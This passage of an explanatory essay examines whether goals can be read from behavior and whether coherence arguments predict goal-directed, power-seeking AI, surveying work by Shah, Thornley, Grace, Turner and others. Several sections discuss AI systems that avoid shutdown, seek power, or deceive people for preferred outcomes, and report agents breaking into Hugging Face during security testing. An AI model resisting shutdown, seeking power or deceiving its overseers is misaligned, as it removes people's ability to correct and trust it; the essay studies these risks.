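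C(k) = (q + rk²) / (2(k − 1)).

Setting the derivative with respect to k to zero gives k² − 2k = q/r. The solution above 1 is

k = 1 + √(1 + q/r).

Since q/r is never negative, the square root is at least 1 and k is at least 2. Controllers with k between 1 and 2 keep the broom upright, but no cost of this form makes them optimal. The table gives the total cost for three controllers when r is 1.

| k | Cost when leaning is free (q = 0) | Cost when q = 3 |
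|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 5.25 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 3.50 |
| 3 | 2.25 | 3.00 |

For any q and r, the controller with k = 1.5 costs q + 2.25r and the one with k = 2 costs 0.5q + 2r, which is always less. The weaker controller lets the broom lean for so long that it uses more effort in total. An optimal controller has to bring the broom back at least as fast as it would have fallen. (When q is 0, the comparison covers only controllers that bring the broom upright, because letting it fall would cost nothing.)

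More elaborate controllers can't do better than u = −k*x, where k* is the optimal value of k. For any controller that brings the broom upright, the total cost equals rk* plus r times the sum over time of (u + k*x)². That sum is never negative, and it is zero only if u = −k*x throughout.

An observer can therefore refute the claim that a controller minimizes some quadratic cost without knowing q or r, by timing how fast the broom comes back. If the controller passes this test, the observer can also calculate the ratio of the two weights from q/r = k(k − 2). For k = 3, the ratio is 3. If the weight on effort, r, then doubled, the ratio would fall to 1.5 and k should fall to about 2.58, which the observer can check.

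These results depend on the form of the cost function. If the theorist may add a term that multiplies x by u, then (u + 1.5x)² is allowed, and the controller with k = 1.5 has zero cost. Like the indicator utility, this function penalizes any departure from what the controller does.

Less suspicious additions can have the same effect. If later costs count for less, with a cost at time t multiplied by exp(−t), the total becomes (q + rk²) / (2k − 1), which is lowest when q/r = k(k − 1). That ratio is positive for every k above 1, so every controller that keeps the broom up is optimal for some q and r. A theorist could instead assume that the controller's designer thought the broom fell at three quarters of its real speed, and then any k of at least 1.5 is optimal for some q and r.

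The restriction therefore needs evidence other than the behavior. If a motor balances the broom, an engineer could measure how much electricity each correction uses and whether that depends on the lean. The designer's notes might record the assumed speed of falling. If a person balances the broom, a theorist would need similar evidence about the person's effort and foresight.

### Judging principles by their length

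If there is no measurement and no reason to exclude a particular form, a theorist can prefer the simplest explanation that fits. Beren Millidge proposes judging the free energy principle this way. Physicists derive the motion of objects from a principle of least action, which requires a formula called a Lagrangian for each kind of system. Millidge notes that someone could probably find a Lagrangian for any motion, so the principle can't strictly be refuted. To show it is better than some other irrefutable principles, Millidge invents the "Principle of Prime Action", by which objects always move so that their action is a prime number. This also fits every motion, but Millidge suspects, without having done the math, that its formulas would be far less simple.

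The Solomonoff prior makes this idea precise by halving a hypothesis's weight for every extra bit in the shortest computer program for it. A hypothesis that needs 20 more bits than its rival gets about a millionth of its rival's weight. Millidge would count a principle as falsified, for practical purposes, if its weight were extremely low and another principle explained the same data.

Description length can identify some empty claims about goals. If a machine twitches left or right 1,000 times without any pattern, its behavior takes about 1,000 bits to describe. Its indicator utility has to contain the same list of twitches, so saying that the machine maximizes this utility makes the description slightly longer. But the underpowered car's goal takes only a few words to state, and it accounts for the whole detour and implies a different route on a different hill.

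But the lengths depend on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which a favored hypothesis takes a single bit. Translating between two languages changes every length by at most a fixed amount, but that amount can be large. No program can find the shortest description of everything, so researchers also have to use approximations.

### A chess player who wants to lose

Simplicity is harder to use as a criterion when the aim is to learn what someone wants. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) considers an AI system that tries to infer a person's reward function from behavior. People make mistakes, so the system also has to infer a planner, a rule that turns a reward function into a policy. A planner and a reward function are compatible with the person if together they produce the person's policy.

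Suppose a man plays chess and usually wins. The obvious explanation is that he wants to win and plans fairly well. But at least four other pairs produce the same moves:

| What he wants | How he plans |
|---|---|
| Nothing, since every outcome has zero reward | He makes these moves whatever he wants |
| To make exactly the moves he makes | He takes the most rewarding move |
| To avoid exactly the moves he makes | He takes the least rewarding move |
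| To lose | He plans as before, but for the opposite of what he wants |

Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from behavior, has long had to deal with rewards that don't determine a unique policy or can't be told apart, such as the constant reward. Watching an optimal agent in many environments can resolve much of that ambiguity. That doesn't help here, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the person's behavior in every situation is known, and all five explanations of the chess player fit every move he will ever make.

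They then ask whether the sensible explanation is at least the simplest. The first three pairs in the table, all absurd, are about as simple as any compatible pair can be, and the proof takes two steps. First, applying a compatible pair's planner to its reward function yields the policy, so a program for the policy needs only a few more instructions than the shortest program for a compatible pair. Second, each absurd pair is easy to build from the policy. One needs a planner that ignores the reward and outputs the policy, and the other two need a reward of 1 or −1 for each move that matches the policy. If the shortest compatible pair takes a million bits and each step adds 100, the absurd pairs take at most 1,000,200.

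The explanation that the man wants to lose is even easier to construct. Whatever the original planner and reward function were, it takes two short instructions to reverse the reward function and make the planner reverse it back. This explanation is therefore about as simple as the sensible one, so a system can't use simplicity to decide whether to help him win or lose.

Simplicity can be a good guide to people's behavior even when it is a poor guide to their preferences. The shortest program for the man's moves may well contain the goal of winning, so a researcher who looks for the shortest program could find the right one and use it to predict his moves. But this wouldn't show that he wants to win, because the absurd pairs can contain the same instructions, with the goal of winning built into the planner or used to calculate a reward for each move.

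Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the sensible pair for a real person is more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to separate each of the person's biases from their tastes. Unlike the result about the absurd pairs, this is a conjecture supported by examples. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account must specify how much of each price was a mistake. People from different cultures, and even the same person on different occasions, make such judgments differently, which suggests that behavior alone doesn't determine them.

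Some obvious repairs fail. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't rule out the planner that ignores its reward, because it runs about as fast as the policy itself. Limiting the complexity of only the reward or only the planner leaves at least one absurd pair. Requiring the two to be about equally complex excludes the three simplest absurd pairs but allows mixtures of them, such as a planner that ignores the reward in some situations and follows an indicator reward in the rest.

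### Assumptions about planning

Only what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, about what people are likely to want or what counts as reasonable planning, can rule out the absurd pairs. The economists' tests of shoppers rely on a strong assumption of this kind, that people choose the best basket they can afford. If we allow that people might instead choose the worst basket or ignore their tastes, no set of purchases can refute the claim that they have a stable utility function.

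A common, weaker assumption is that people are noisily rational, meaning they choose better options more often but not always. The probability of choosing an option is then proportional to exp(βV), where V is the option's value and β is positive. If someone carries an umbrella on 80 percent of cloudy mornings, the odds are four to one, and β times the difference in value between carrying it and leaving it is ln 4, about 1.39. The assumption excludes a person who reliably does the opposite of what they want, because that would require a negative β.

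Assuming noisy rationality leads to wrong inferences when a person's mistakes are systematic. Suppose a man who is trying to quit smoking lights a cigarette on nine days out of ten. Under the model, he prefers smoking, with β times the difference equal to ln 9, or about 2.2, and another year of the same behavior would only strengthen that conclusion. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest looking for an assumption between this one and simplicity alone. They say other researchers have made a promising attempt, which starts from a noisily rational planner and lets it adapt to a person's systematic errors.

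People routinely judge one another's wishes and mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions that they didn't learn from observation alone. A researcher could try to identify these assumptions and build them into a system. People's agreement would let the researcher fix the assumptions before seeing the behavior the system has to interpret, though it wouldn't prove them correct.

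Evidence about how someone reaches a decision can also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds one particular pair of cards, but Bob is betting very confidently. Alice calls, and her call fits two explanations. She may want the money and think the cards make her likely to win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and take his confidence as a sign that he will.

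If Alice were a computer program, a programmer could read the code to find out what she wants. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half, while the other estimates it from Bob's behavior and calls if it is below one half. But the programmer has to know that the variable called "chance of winning" represents that chance. For a human Alice, a neuroscientist would have to establish what the corresponding brain activity represents before using it to infer what she wants.

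## Whether coherence arguments predict goal-directed AI

People who worry about future AI systems can't examine them yet, so they have tried to predict their behavior from general principles. The best-known attempt is the coherence argument. Its proponents claim that an agent that avoids self-defeating choices must act as if it maximizes expected utility. They expect very capable AI systems to avoid such choices, and conclude that these systems will be goal-directed. A system is goal-directed in this sense if the best way to predict its actions, even in new circumstances, is to ask which outcomes they bring about.

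Stephen Omohundro gave an early version of the argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He argued that AI systems will want to be rational, will turn their goals into utility functions, and will protect those functions from modification. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI alignment, illustrates the first step with a series of trades. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries, and cherries to apples, and will pay a cent for each improvement. It starts with an apple and pays to swap it for a cherry, then a banana, then an apple again, which leaves it with the same fruit and three cents less. After ten rounds it has lost 30 cents, while an agent with a consistent ranking would have stopped at its favorite fruit.

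Goal-directed AI is a worry because many different goals call for the same means, such as money, computing power and staying switched on. A capable agent with almost any goal might therefore compete with people for resources.

### Looking coherent

In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, Shah grants that a superintelligent system would look coherent to us, because it could find and fix any exploitable failure that we could find. But looking coherent rules out no behavior, since the indicator utility makes even the twitching robot a maximizer. Shah also describes an agent that always picks the option whose name begins with "A", and one that follows a randomly generated list of responses to every possible history. Nobody can exploit these agents in any clear sense, because it is hard to say what would count as a loss for them.

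Making such an agent intelligent doesn't give it goals either. It might accurately predict how each action would change the world without using those predictions to choose what to do. Shah agrees that nobody would build this agent, but points out that this follows from what engineers choose to build, not from the requirements of rationality.

Shah makes a similar point about the fear that a slightly wrong utility function would be catastrophic. Suppose a function assigns 1 to acceptable histories and 0 to all others, but someone mistakenly assigns 1 to a history in which Shah stubs his toe. This small error would lead to a stubbed toe at worst. Catastrophe requires an error about something broader, such as whether people care that their experiences are real.

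In a later comment, Shah imagined a universe without chance, in which an AI system predicts everything perfectly. There the standard expected utility theorem implies only that the system's ranking is consistent, so if it chooses X over Y and Y over Z, it chooses X over Z. An advanced AI system could be just as dangerous in that universe, but it is hard to see how anyone could derive the danger from that condition alone.

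Shah conceded that expected utility maximization isn't vacuous if we know a system's counterfactual behavior, meaning what it would do in situations that don't arise. For example, suppose a lab can restart a program from the same state and offer it any two of three complete histories. A single choice can't form a cycle, but two of the eight possible patterns of choices across the three pairs do. The test works only if the histories don't record which option was refused. Shah said his concession might justify changing his title to "Coherence arguments do not imply AI risk". It wouldn't change his main point, because a program without cycles could still rank any of the three histories first.

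Some readers doubt that anyone made the argument Shah attacks. Omohundro defined an AI system as one that has goals, so he assumed goal-directedness. Yudkowsky's essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* also assumes preferences, and allows that someone might prefer particular apples to other apples. On this reading, coherence arguments show only how an agent that already has goals should pursue them. Shah agrees that they show this, but says Yudkowsky's essay and talks led people to believe something stronger.

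### A ticket, a dollar and a violin lesson

The philosopher Elliott Thornley disputes an earlier step. The argument needs a theorem showing that an agent is liable to choose a dominated strategy unless some utility function represents its preferences. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Thornley argues that no such theorem exists. The most cited theorem, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, shows that if an agent's preferences among gambles meet certain conditions, some utility function represents them. It doesn't show that agents who violate the conditions lose anything. The complete class theorem does concern domination, but only for a loss function chosen in advance.

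One of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, completeness, requires an agent to prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them. Suppose a woman can't choose between a theater ticket and a violin lesson, and adding a dollar to the ticket doesn't help. She isn't indifferent, because then she would choose the ticket with the dollar. Her indecision seems to make her exploitable. She could swap the ticket and the dollar for the lesson, and then swap the lesson for the ticket alone. She has no preference against either swap, but together they cost her a dollar.

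Thornley replies that she can protect her dollar by never choosing anything worse than an option she has already turned down. Once she has given up the ticket and the dollar for the lesson, she may not exchange the lesson for the ticket alone. Yet no utility function over the prizes represents her preferences. She would accept either option in a choice between the lesson and the ticket, whether or not the ticket comes with the dollar, so the lesson, the ticket alone, and the ticket with the dollar would all need the same utility. But she prefers the ticket with the dollar to the ticket alone.

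As Shah points out, a theorist could still find a utility function over the agent's complete history of trades. Thornley's objection is that the conclusion doesn't follow when utility depends only on the prizes. When utility may depend on the whole history, the conclusion does follow, but Shah's objection is that it then rules out no behavior.

The strongest reply to Thornley is that an agent with incomplete preferences might do better by completing them. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, had compared such an agent to a committee whose members each maximize their own utility. He reconsiders the comparison in *Why Not Subagents?* because Nate Soares had argued that the members would make contracts with one another.

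A contract could help a committee that accepts an offer only if no member loses by it. Suppose the members are Ann and Bob, and they expect one of two equally likely offers. In one, Ann gains 3 units of utility and Bob loses 1. In the other, Bob gains 3 and Ann loses 1. Whoever would lose vetoes the offer, so both get nothing. If they agree in advance to accept whichever offer comes, each has an expected gain of 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1. The committee then acts as if it maximizes the sum of their utilities.

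But this works only if the members foresee the offers and can bind themselves before learning which one will come. If the committee first meets after Ann's offer has arrived, the members can't make this bargain, because Bob would only lose. The reply shows that some agents would gain from completing their preferences, but not that all would. This could matter in practice, because Thornley has proposed training AI systems to have incomplete preferences so that they won't give anything up to prevent a shutdown.

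### Pressure from inside the agent

Coherence might also make goal-directed behavior more likely without requiring it. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, objects that Shah's argument addresses what coherence logically implies, but a forecast needs to address how likely goal-directed behavior is. She adds that behavior that is coherent under some preferences may still be incoherent given what the agent actually wants.

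Her example is an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for evening-only access instead of $5 for the ordinary membership. If the program has separate preferences for gym access, better memberships and saving money, and weights them differently in different comparisons, it is wasting money by its own standards, even though an observer could say that it wanted exactly this sequence of purchases. It then has a reason to change if it can detect the problem. Its makers also have a reason to change it, and more consistent programs might outcompete it.

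Grace illustrates such hidden conflicts with two parked cars. The couple in one are happy to sit there, while the couple in the other can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. The cars behave identically for now, but the second is more likely to drive off.

She also expects these changes to make agents more goal-directed. If an agent sometimes trades ten blue balls for a red one and sometimes refuses to, depending on how the offer is worded, it will probably settle on a fixed exchange rate, such as twelve blue balls for one red. It is much less likely to end up wanting the exact sequence of trades it happens to make. Since it no longer works against itself, it will also get more of what it wants.

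Grace is careful about how strong this pressure is. Humans still violate expected utility theory after hundreds of thousands of years. In a well-known example, the Allais paradox, many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with a 10 percent chance of $5 million, an 89 percent chance of $1 million and a 1 percent chance of nothing. That implies

0.11 × U($1 million) > 0.10 × U($5 million) + 0.01 × U($0).

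Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with a 10 percent chance of $5 million, an 89 percent chance of $1 million and a 1 percent chance of nothing. The same people often prefer a 10 percent chance of $5 million to an 11 percent chance of $1 million. These two choices are inconsistent under expected utility theory, but many of the people who make them see nothing to correct. Coherence arguments also give an agent no reason to change a strange preference that it holds consistently, such as valuing red balls more on Tuesdays.

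Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, replied that Grace doesn't explain what a preference inside an agent is, and defines preferences only by how the agent tends to behave. He compared utility to the health points of video game characters, who die when their points reach zero. Someone might prove theorems about health points, and real people do die of injuries, but a surgeon who tried to design the artificial liver with the most health points would learn nothing about livers. Daniel Kokotajlo answered that if theorems showed doctors how to use health points to decide whom to treat first, that would be a major advance. Ngo agreed, but thinks that researchers who use utility to reason about how to design AI systems are in the same position as the surgeon.

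Ngo's objection doesn't refute the gym example, because an engineer might find the three conflicting preferences in the program's code. It does apply to trained neural networks until someone can overcome the difficulty that arose with Alice's poker game and identify the networks' preferences independently of their choices.

Shah and Grace largely agreed in the end. Shah accepts that an agent which weakly has goals might come to pursue them more strongly, but he doesn't think intelligence alone gives an agent even weak goals. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) similarly concludes that there is some pressure toward coherence, and arguably toward goal-directedness, if an agent starts with a minimal amount of it.

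### Resources that anyone can count

Wentworth avoids the question of inner preferences by specifying what counts as a resource. In a 2022 essay on the "measuring stick of utility", he argues that coherence theorems depend on something like money, which an agent can spend on many things and always wants more of.

Suppose one hospital ward can save an extra life for every $20,000 it receives, and another can save one for every $80,000. Moving $80,000 from the second ward to the first loses one life and saves four. If no transfer would save more lives overall, every ward spends the same amount on the last life it saves, and the hospital spends as if it were maximizing lives saved. We can check this from its accounts without asking what the managers want.

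Coherence becomes testable if the theorist fixes a list of goods and assumes that more is better, as economists do. A warehouse robot that could deliver more parcels with the same battery charge fails the test, and so does one that spends its whole charge twitching. The theorist cannot explain the twitching as the robot's goal, because only parcels and charge count.

However, the method doesn't show that advanced AI systems will pass. It also requires knowing what a system's resources are, which is obvious for a hospital but much less obvious for a neural network. Wentworth considers the problem of finding a suitable measuring stick unsolved.

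### Training that grades outcomes

In a 2026 comment on Shah's essay, Yudkowsky gave a reason to expect AI systems to pass such a test. He argued that the objection about histories rests on a misunderstanding of how the argument works. Almost any training that grades later outcomes will penalize strategies that run in circles, and natural selection does the same to organisms. An AI system could in principle prefer circular trades to everything else, but training would eliminate that preference.

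Yudkowsky's example of the result is a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI Reveals How AI Agents Breached Hugging Face* (Underhill, 2026) reports that AI agents broke into the company's systems during security testing by OpenAI. Yudkowsky argues that agents with arbitrary preferences about each local step would have been too incoherent to break in.

Another commenter replied that Yudkowsky had supplied the premise that Shah said was missing. The argument must show that the system cares about outcomes, and that a capable system that cares about outcomes will be dangerous. The coherence theorems help establish only the second claim. The commenter accepts that training can make a system care about outcomes, especially through reinforcement learning in which a computer checks whether the finished answer or program is correct. The two sides then argued over whether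 "coherence argument" covers claims about training. This dispute is about terminology, since both expect training on outcomes to produce systems that pursue outcomes.

They may still disagree about how completely it will do so. The commenter gives the example of a classroom stock market where the students don't care about the final outcome. If they only want prices to match their favorite numbers for a moment, they will leave easy profits for others. A third participant replies that these students would soon run out of money, so traders with consistent strategies would come to dominate the market. This is right if losing money removes traders from the market. But if the teacher gives everyone new play money each morning, the students can go on as before.

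Grading outcomes also removes a preference only if that preference lowers the grade. Suppose a company trains a robot to deliver as many parcels as it can, and the robot prefers blue corridors. Training will tend to remove the preference if the blue route is ten seconds longer, but if the routes are equally long, the preference doesn't lower the grade. A preference that matters only in situations absent from training will survive too, so a trained system could care about how it gets results as well as the results themselves.

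*Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, an essay on artificial superintelligence, argues that something must explain how an AI system finds actions that accomplish impressive feats. One possible explanation is that the system wants certain future outcomes and searches for actions that bring them about. Another is imitation, since a program that has learned from millions of human plans can write a good plan without wanting its result. Imitation becomes a weaker explanation as the feats go beyond anything people have done.

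According to *Foom and Doom 2: Technical Alignment Is Hard*, Yudkowsky and others seem to expect that superintelligent systems will by default act as if they cared only about consequences, and this expectation underlies many of Yudkowsky's other beliefs. A reader objected that Yudkowsky never says all of a system's preferences will concern future outcomes. The difference matters for safety because a system that cares only about outcomes would deceive people whenever that led to an outcome it preferred, while one that also dislikes deceiving people might accept a worse outcome to avoid doing so.

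Some researchers think that long tasks require coherence. A job that takes weeks and thousands of actions will fail if the system keeps changing its aim, so any system that completes it must behave much like an agent pursuing that job as a goal. This is a good argument about how a model behaves during a single job, but it gives less reason to think the model has goals between jobs. In an online discussion of this argument, one participant observed that language models don't try to obtain more tasks, as they might if their goal were to complete as many as possible. Another replied that instruction-following alone didn't explain what the models did in some experiments.

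### How much depends on caring about end states

A small example shows what the premise about outcomes adds. An agent acts twice, choosing left or right each time. If it first goes left, it ends in state A whatever it does next, as if it had been switched off. If it first goes right, its second action determines whether it ends in B or C.

Suppose we know nothing about the agent's utilities, and treat every ranking of the three end states as equally likely. Each state then has a one-in-three chance of being best. The agent can reach two of them by going right, so right is the best first action two times in three. If utilities instead depend on the full history, there are four histories to rank: left-left, left-right, right-left and right-right. Two begin with left and two with right, so each first action is best half the time. The gap between these two probabilities widens if the agent gets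 more choices after going right that lead to different end states.

| Choices left after going right | Right is best, with utilities over end states | Right is best, with utilities over full histories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 in 3 | 1 in 2 |
| 2 | 4 in 5 | 1 in 2 |
| 3 | 8 in 9 | 1 in 2 |

The agent is perfectly coherent in both columns, but it tends to avoid being switched off only when it cares about end states. That tendency therefore comes from the assumption that it cares about end states, not from coherence.

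Alexander Turner and colleagues, including Shah, proved a general version in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). They consider the ways to reassign a reward function's rewards among the states. With rewards of 1, 2 and 3 for the three end states, there are six assignments, and right is best in four of them. The proof extends this reasoning to environments in which one action leaves more options open than another, and shows that this action is optimal for most reward functions. Turner also pointed out that the tendency disappears when utility depends on the full history of actions and observations, as in the last column of the table.

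Turner and colleagues improve on earlier formal work by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Soares, who had assumed that extra resources let an agent do strictly better. That assumption is false for the twitching robot. Turner and colleagues derive the value of keeping options open, and treat the twitching robot's reward function as a rare exception.

One criticism is that engineers don't pick reward functions at random. If they train the agent so that A is its favorite state 90 percent of the time, it will go right only 10 percent of the time. Turner acknowledged that real rewards aren't drawn from the distributions in his theorems, but thought the results still showed an underlying pressure. A second criticism is that the theorems describe optimal policies, while trained systems may not be optimal or pursue reward. Turner argued in 2022 that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it and needn't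 become the system's goal.

Gallow, a philosopher, asks what we can predict about a superintelligent agent if we know nothing about its desires. He finds biases toward options that offer more choices later, as in the example, toward preserving one's own desires, and toward leaving less to chance. Suppose a coin toss decides between B and C after the agent goes right, and utilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The expected utility of going right is then the average of B and C, which exceeds A only half the time, so more possible end states don't help unless the agent can choose among them. If a fourth state, D, is also available for certain, the toss is best 29 percent of the time, while A and D are each best about 35 percent of the time. But Gallow finds no general bias toward acquiring resources or improving oneself, and he concludes that the biases he does find give at best weak support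 to predictions of catastrophe.

### Testing language models for coherence

Researchers can also measure whether existing systems are coherent. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues asked language models which of two outcomes they preferred, using a list of 500 outcomes described in text. They presented each pair in both orders and repeated the questions to estimate how often a model chose each outcome. They then fitted a model in which the utility of an outcome varies around an average. The probability of choosing x over y is

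Φ[(μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)],

where μ is the average utility, σ measures how much it varies, and Φ converts the result into a probability by means of the bell curve. If x has an average utility 1 higher than y and both σs are 1, the model chooses x about 76 percent of the time.

Larger models fitted this description better. In the largest, fewer than 1 percent of triples of outcomes formed a cycle, compared with the 25 percent expected from random answers and about 1 percent expected from a chooser with a fixed ranking who randomly reversed one answer in a hundred. Larger models also gave gambles utilities closer to the average utility of their possible results, and the largest models picked the outcome with the highest fitted utility in more than 60 percent of open-ended questions.

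These results are much more informative than finding a utility function for the twitching robot, because the same 500 outcomes appear in many pairs and a utility function would fit random answers poorly. But critics found that the order of the options sometimes affects a model's answer more than the options' content. Suppose a model chooses x 90 percent of the time when x comes first and 30 percent when it comes second. Averaging the two orders gives 60 percent, which looks like a mild preference for x. Defenders of the study reply that order is one more source of the variation that σ measures.

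That reply explains why the fitted model survives, but the AI could still lose money even if its averaged preferences contained no cycles. Suppose a trader offers to swap the AI's y for x for a cent, mentioning x first, and the AI accepts 90 percent of the time. The trader then offers to swap x back for y for another cent, mentioning y first, and the AI accepts 70 percent of the time. If the cents don't affect its answers, the AI has a 63 percent chance of ending up with y again and two cents less.

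The study also leaves open whether the models act on their stated preferences. A model trained on millions of human opinions could consistently rank a famine as worse than a sprained ankle, however the question is worded, without ever acting to prevent famines.

In 2023, the economists Yiting Chen, Tracy Xiao Liu, You Shan and Songfa Zhong gave GPT-3.5 the kind of budget test that Choi and colleagues had given Dutch adults. The model made 25 decisions in each of four areas: risk, spending now or later, sharing with others, and food. Its average score on Afriat's efficiency index was above 0.99 in every area, higher than that of the 347 people who took the same test. Random choosers averaged 0.659 on the Dutch budgets, a rough guide to what they would have scored here.

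A high score doesn't require much weighing of alternatives, as with the Dutch participants who always favored one account. A program that always spends half its money on each of two goods would also score a perfect 1. GPT-3.5's scores fell when the researchers described the prices differently or offered a short list of options instead of a continuous range. If its choices had depended only on the goods, rewording the prices would have made no difference.

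Other researchers use "coherence" to mean that a system pursues the same thing every time. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), by Alexander Hägele, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, examines whether AI systems fail by consistently aiming at the wrong thing or by behaving unpredictably. They run a model many times on the same task and split its error into bias (the error of its average answer) and variance (the spread around that average). If the right answer is 5 and the model always answers 7, its average squared error of 4 is all bias. If it gives 3 half the time and 7 the other half, the error is still 4 but is all variance. They measure incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance.

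They found that failures became more incoherent the longer models spent reasoning and acting. The effect of model size depended on the experiment, but in several settings larger models were more incoherent. This is evidence against the view that capable systems must fail by competently pursuing a wrong goal. It is compatible with the finding that larger models have fewer preference cycles, because a model can rank outcomes consistently and still make unpredictable mistakes in a long task. Incoherence here is the share of squared error due to variance, so it can rise even when the variance falls. If the squared error falls from 4 to 1 and the share due to variance rises from a quarter to a half, the model counts as more incoherent, although its variance has fallen from 1 to 0.5.

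## Tests of goal-directedness that an AI system can fail

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that a system has goals to the extent that attributing goals to it helps to predict what it does. He called predicting behavior this way the intentional stance, and predicting it from the laws of physics and the system's physical makeup the physical stance. Predictions can fail, so on Dennett's view a system can fail to have goals. But an observer who may attribute any goal can always find one that fits, such as the indicator utility. A test based on Dennett's proposal must therefore specify which goals an observer may attribute and what baseline the resulting predictions must outperform.

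### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) requires a claim that a system has a goal to explain the system's behavior better than a mechanical description does. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, which Newtonian physics predicts directly. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating when it's too cold" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple. AlphaGo contains a neural network that plays Go well just by reacting to the current position, but listing the network's weights would take far longer than saying that it wants to win.

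To make the comparison exact, the observer starts with a collection of possible devices and a collection of possible agents. A device is a rule that turns inputs into outputs. An agent pursues some utility function, with occasional mistakes. Each collection gives the observed behavior a probability, averaged over its members. If the observer initially considers agents and devices equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

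P(agent | behavior) = P(behavior | agents) / [P(behavior | agents) + P(behavior | devices)].

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four colored balloons. They described the triangle either as a device, which chooses each move from the previous move and whatever is in front of it, or as an agent, which heads for one of the balloons. The table gives the surprisal of several paths under each description, and the description with the lower surprisal fits the path better.

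| Path | Devices | Agents | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| In circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| To a balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| 100 random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, with probability 0.92 |

The circling triangle fails the test only because circling isn't one of the four goals. If we add a fifth goal that rewards each next step of the circle, the surprisal under the agent description falls from 37.5 to about 4.9, and the test classifies the triangle as an agent. Orseau and colleagues made a milder change of this kind for a path that led toward the magenta balloon and then turned off to the green one. The path's surprisal was 92.1 under the agent description with a single fixed goal, compared with 64.5 under the device description. Allowing the agent to switch goals occasionally lowered its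 figure to 30.3, which reversed the test's result, although the addition is reasonable because people do change their minds.

The random path shows another problem, which is that the comparison does not allow the answer "neither". Giving each of the four directions a probability of one quarter at every step yields a surprisal of 100 × ln 4, or 138.6, which is lower than under either description.

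### How much better than chance

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, also start from Dennett, but they compare the goal-based prediction with random guessing. In their example, a mouse stands in the middle of a corridor with cheese at one end. The cheese is equally likely to be at the left or right end, and the mouse can tell which.

The observer chooses which outcomes the utility function may depend on, here whether the mouse gets the cheese, and assumes a utility of 1 for cheese and −1 for no cheese. The utility function alone doesn't predict how often the mouse will succeed, because real agents make mistakes. For each success rate, the observer therefore takes the most random policy that achieves it, which avoids assuming anything else about the mouse. With a single choice, that policy picks each option with probability proportional to exp(βU), where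 U is the option's utility and a higher β gives a higher success rate. Researchers can use the same formula to infer a noisily rational person's rewards. The observer then picks the β that best predicts this mouse. The score is the average log probability of the mouse's moves under the resulting policy, minus their average log probability under a coin toss.

If the mouse goes toward the cheese with probability p, the best prediction is p itself, and the score is

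MEG = p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) + ln 2.

For a mouse that goes toward the cheese 90 percent of the time, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) is 0.9 × (−0.105) + 0.1 × (−2.303) + 0.693, or about 0.37 nats per choice, with β equal to ln 3. A mouse that succeeds 80 percent of the time scores 0.19, a random one 0, and a perfect one 0.69. A mouse that goes toward the cheese 10 percent of the time also scores 0.37, because it avoids the cheese as reliably as the first mouse seeks it.

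Scores add up over repeated choices. A mouse that goes toward the cheese in nine out of ten trials scores 3.7 nats, so its record is e^3.7, or about 40, times as probable under the cheese hypothesis as under coin tossing. A high total can come from a long record as well as from a strong tendency, so MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as an amount of evidence.

If the observer doesn't know the utility function, the procedure computes a score for every function in a stated class and keeps the highest. The table shows how much the result depends on the class.

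| Mouse | Utility depends on getting cheese | Utility depends on ending up left or right | Utility depends on the cheese's position and the mouse's move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always toward the cheese | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Toward the cheese 90 percent of the time | 0.37 | 0 | 0.37 |
| Always away from the cheese | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Always left | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Random | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column allows the indicator utility, so every deterministic mouse gets the maximum score. The machine that twitches left, right, right, left would also get it, scoring 4 × 0.69 = 2.77. Only randomness lowers this score, so it measures predictability. In the other two columns, a perfectly predictable mouse can score 0, so a claim about its goals can be wrong.

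MacDermott and colleagues point out this problem and avoid it by letting the observer leave the system's own actions out of the utility function. They add that measuring how goal-directed a language model is toward the text it produces wouldn't be very informative. So the claim that a system is goal-directed has no definite content until someone lists the outcomes that could be its goals.

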